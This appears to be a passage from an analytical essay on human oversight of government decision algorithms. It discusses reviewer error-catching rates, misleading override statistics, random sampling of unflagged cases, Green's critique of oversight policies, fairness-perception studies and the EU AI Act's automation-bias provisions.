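The error rate was roughly half as high in cases with some human involvement. But this was not an experiment, and the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach a member of staff. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full interview to a quick look at a screen.

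The 44% error rate also doesn't show what share of the software's errors staff caught, because the published figures are consistent with both a high share and one near zero. Suppose staff received the same mix of cases that the software decided alone, so that 85 of every 100 proposed findings were wrong and 15 were right. If they confirmed all 15 and ended with an error rate of 44%, they must have let about 12 wrong findings through and stopped the other 73, or 86% of the errors. If staff instead received findings that were more often right to begin with, they may have caught almost none of the errors.

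Even on the generous reading, about 9,900 fraud findings were wrong after a human had taken part. When a filter is wrong 85% of the time, reviewers have so many errors to catch that many get through even when the reviewers do good work. Fixing the filter would have helped more people than adding reviewers.

### What an override rate leaves out

A high override rate is as hard to interpret as a low one, although agencies often cite overrides as evidence that their staff think for themselves. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 flags, of which 1,000 are wrong, and each office rejects 1,000. One office checks the files, while the other rejects flags at random. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the second office would catch only about 100 of the wrong flags.

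| | Office that checks | Office that rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong flags rejected | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags rejected | 0 | 900 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 0 | 900 |
| Errors after review | 0 | 1,800 |

The first office removes every error, while the second nearly doubles the number of errors. The second office's managers could still truthfully tell a court that staff had rejected a thousand recommendations.

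Real overrides can also do harm. Green cites evidence that judges in several parts of the United States often detain defendants whom a tool recommended releasing. Some judges were also harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Most of the immigration officers' overrides in Hausman's study were also against release. Green therefore objects to guidance that treats frequent agreement with software as a sign that the decision is really automated. Staff could meet such a standard by disagreeing more often, whether or not they were right.

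An agency would learn more from measuring both the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject and the share of right ones they reject. It can do this by mixing test files with known answers into the ordinary work, or by having a second team decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's output. The safeguards for AMAS provided for counting corrections, but a count alone would not show whether the corrections were right.

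### Finding errors in files nobody opened

Both rates describe only the cases that reach a reviewer. Suppose a fraud filter wrongly flags 500 honest claimants and misses 500 wrongful claims. For illustration, suppose also that reviewers catch errors at the 19% rate from the hiring experiment, although the rate may well differ in fraud work. They would clear 95 of the honest claimants and wrongly confirm the other 405. Even perfect reviewers would not correct the 500 missed claims, because they would never see them, so 905 of the 1,000 errors would remain at the 19% rate.

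The agency's records would not show those 500, because each file looks the same as one that the filter was right to pass. In other pipelines, the error harms the person passed over, such as a job applicant whose CV no recruiter opens. That applicant usually cannot tell whether a bad filter or strong competition led to the rejection.

Random sampling is the simplest way to find such errors. Suppose 90,000 files went unreviewed. The agency picks 1,000 of them at random, and staff examine them as thoroughly as flagged files. If they find errors in 20 of them, the best estimate is that 2% of the unreviewed files, or 1,800, contain errors. Allowing for chance in the sampling, the true number probably lies between about 1,100 and 2,800.

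A small sample can be falsely reassuring. If staff examine 300 files and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or about 900 errors in a pile of 90,000 files. Comparing groups requires even larger samples, as the study of Dutch student grants found.

The people who examine the sample should not know which files the filter did not flag. Otherwise, they may take the lack of a flag as evidence that there is nothing to find, as the students in the flight simulator did. The agency also has to repeat the exercise, because applicants, staff and software change. It can reduce the burden on the people selected by starting with records it already holds and contacting them only if those records leave real doubt.

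If an agency raises the score needed for a flag, fewer honest people will face investigation and a larger share of the flags may be correct, but the filter will probably miss more cases. Without a sample of unflagged cases, reviewers will see the improvement but not the additional misses.

### Does oversight protect bad systems?

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He argues that such policies do harm as well as failing to help, because they legitimise flawed systems. The argument has five steps:

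1. Governments want to use algorithms in serious decisions, but the algorithms may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid. These faults are reasons not to use them.
2. Oversight policies allow governments to use them anyway, as long as a human supervises the decisions.
3. People cannot reliably supervise in the way the policies expect.
4. The faults therefore remain, but legislators and the public feel reassured and examine the algorithm less closely.
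5. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who handled the case, although managers and suppliers chose and built the system.

One of his examples is *State v Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court required a warning about the tool's limits and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because courts have no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, but if it can change one, the worry about the score's quality remains despite the judge's discretion.

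A case in Detroit illustrates the last step. Police there arrested a Black man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the software's makers also blamed the officers. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked more carefully, but they were not the ones who decided to buy a system with that error rate.

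The third premise is open to challenge. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County did reject many wrong scores, and he accepts that better designs could probably improve oversight. Many of the experiments also compare people who use an algorithm with the algorithm alone, which is the right comparison for an agency considering whether to remove its reviewers. An agency considering whether to adopt the algorithm needs to know whether its staff would do better with it than without it.

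He has a reply that does not depend on the third premise. Even perfect overseers would not make every system acceptable, because accurate facial recognition can still be unjustified surveillance. More reliable oversight also makes it harder to argue against using the system at all. This is true, but if reviewers do remove most errors, some of the public's reassurance is justified, and the remaining objection is to the system's purpose.

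The fourth premise is a claim about politics, and it has the least direct evidence. Testing it would require comparing how closely legislators and courts examine algorithms with and without an oversight rule. The court cases are mixed. In *Haghshenas*, the Canadian judge treated the software as irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, as Green would predict. In the case on airline passenger records, the EU's Court of Justice required human review but also imposed strict conditions on the software.

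Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can supervise it, and to get public or democratic approval before using it. The same objection could apply to this proposal, since an agency can write a thin report and a council can approve it without much thought. But the proposal at least requires evidence about the reviewers in advance, and it gives the decision to people who can refuse the whole system.

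Koulu (2020) similarly warned in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that oversight could become "an empty procedural shell". She also sees value in the human role, because people want officials to use discretion in applying the rules and want to feel that another human being has heard them. An official may make people feel heard without catching any errors.

### Whether a human step makes a process seem fairer

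In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), participants rated the fairness of procedures for predictive policing, school admissions and assigning refugees to towns. They did not learn how any case ended. Each participant read about one of four arrangements:

- A human analysed the case and decided.
- A human always made a separate analysis, with help from an algorithm, and then decided.
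- A human had the final say but usually relied on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm decided, and nobody could overrule it.

Participants rated the second arrangement highest and the fourth lowest. They rated a human who did all the work about the same as one who usually left it to the machine. The official's formal power to decide therefore seems to have raised the ratings somewhat, even when the official seldom used it. Participants' beliefs about accuracy explained part of the differences in ratings.

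Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, used a scenario about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then asked 223 participants to judge either a fully automated system or one that combined software with a human. Participants rated the combined system as more able and more benevolent. Those who rated a system higher on ability and integrity also tended to rate it as fairer.

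Other studies suggest that adding a human step improves perceived fairness in some settings, but not reliably. Yurrita and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons, one of them their own, in which a human supervisor made no significant difference. A third found an improvement, but mainly for simple tasks.

These studies cannot show that perceived fairness rises with the quality of review, because participants judged descriptions and had no record of the reviewers' errors. People did prefer a reviewer who always made a separate analysis, so they responded to how much work was described. But an agency could write the same description for staff who catch 19% of errors and for staff who catch 90%. A better test would also give participants the catch rate and measure whether a low rate reduced their ratings.

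The results lend some support to Green's fourth premise. If adding a human step can make a procedure look fairer before anyone knows whether it works, an agency may gain public trust that its reviewers have not earned. Most people affected by a pipeline know even less than the participants did, since agencies rarely state in their letters how long anyone spent on the file.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

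Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company or body that develops it, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

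These duties do not yet apply to most of the systems relevant here. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems was postponed by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028. The oversight duties themselves did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has mainly gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much, but people who think it demands too little could make the same criticism of the delay.

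Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's reference to automation bias will achieve much. The Act gives the explicit duty on this bias to the provider, who controls the screen design and the instructions. But the bias also depends on workload, time pressure and how managers treat staff who disagree, which only the deployer controls. They think courts could read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26, even though the article does not mention the bias.

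Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the word "aware", because a provider might add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and consider the duty fulfilled. The hiring experiment suggests that this might do little, since even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often followed them. They argue that the Act requires *effective* oversight, so providers should have to show that their measures work. Their reading is sensible, but no court has yet confirmed it.

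Proving a breach would be hard. One mistaken approval does not show automation bias, because a reviewer can be wrong for many reasons. An investigator would need a series of decisions or an experiment, as well as the right answers. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of an employer that interviews four of ten male applicants and three of ten female ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% required by a provider's own fairness test. Yet an overseer might reasonably decide that the numbers are too small to show anything, and EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage for deciding the question.

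The Act's duty to guard against automation bias may also leave out some systems that cause it, because the duty does not apply when a provider relies on the exemption for tools that do not materially influence decisions. Meeting the duty does not protect an organisation under data protection law either, because under the SCHUFA judgment a score can count as an automated decision however well the overseer knows about automation bias.

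Reviewers who are too suspicious of a system would also make errors. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A provider that wants to be safe might design the system to encourage disagreement, and some people would be wrongly refused or investigated as a result.

Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI. The most rigorous option they consider is to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect little support for imposing that cost on every high-risk system. A large agency could start with a cheaper test by planting a few hundred files with known errors in its reviewers' ordinary work and publishing how many they caught.
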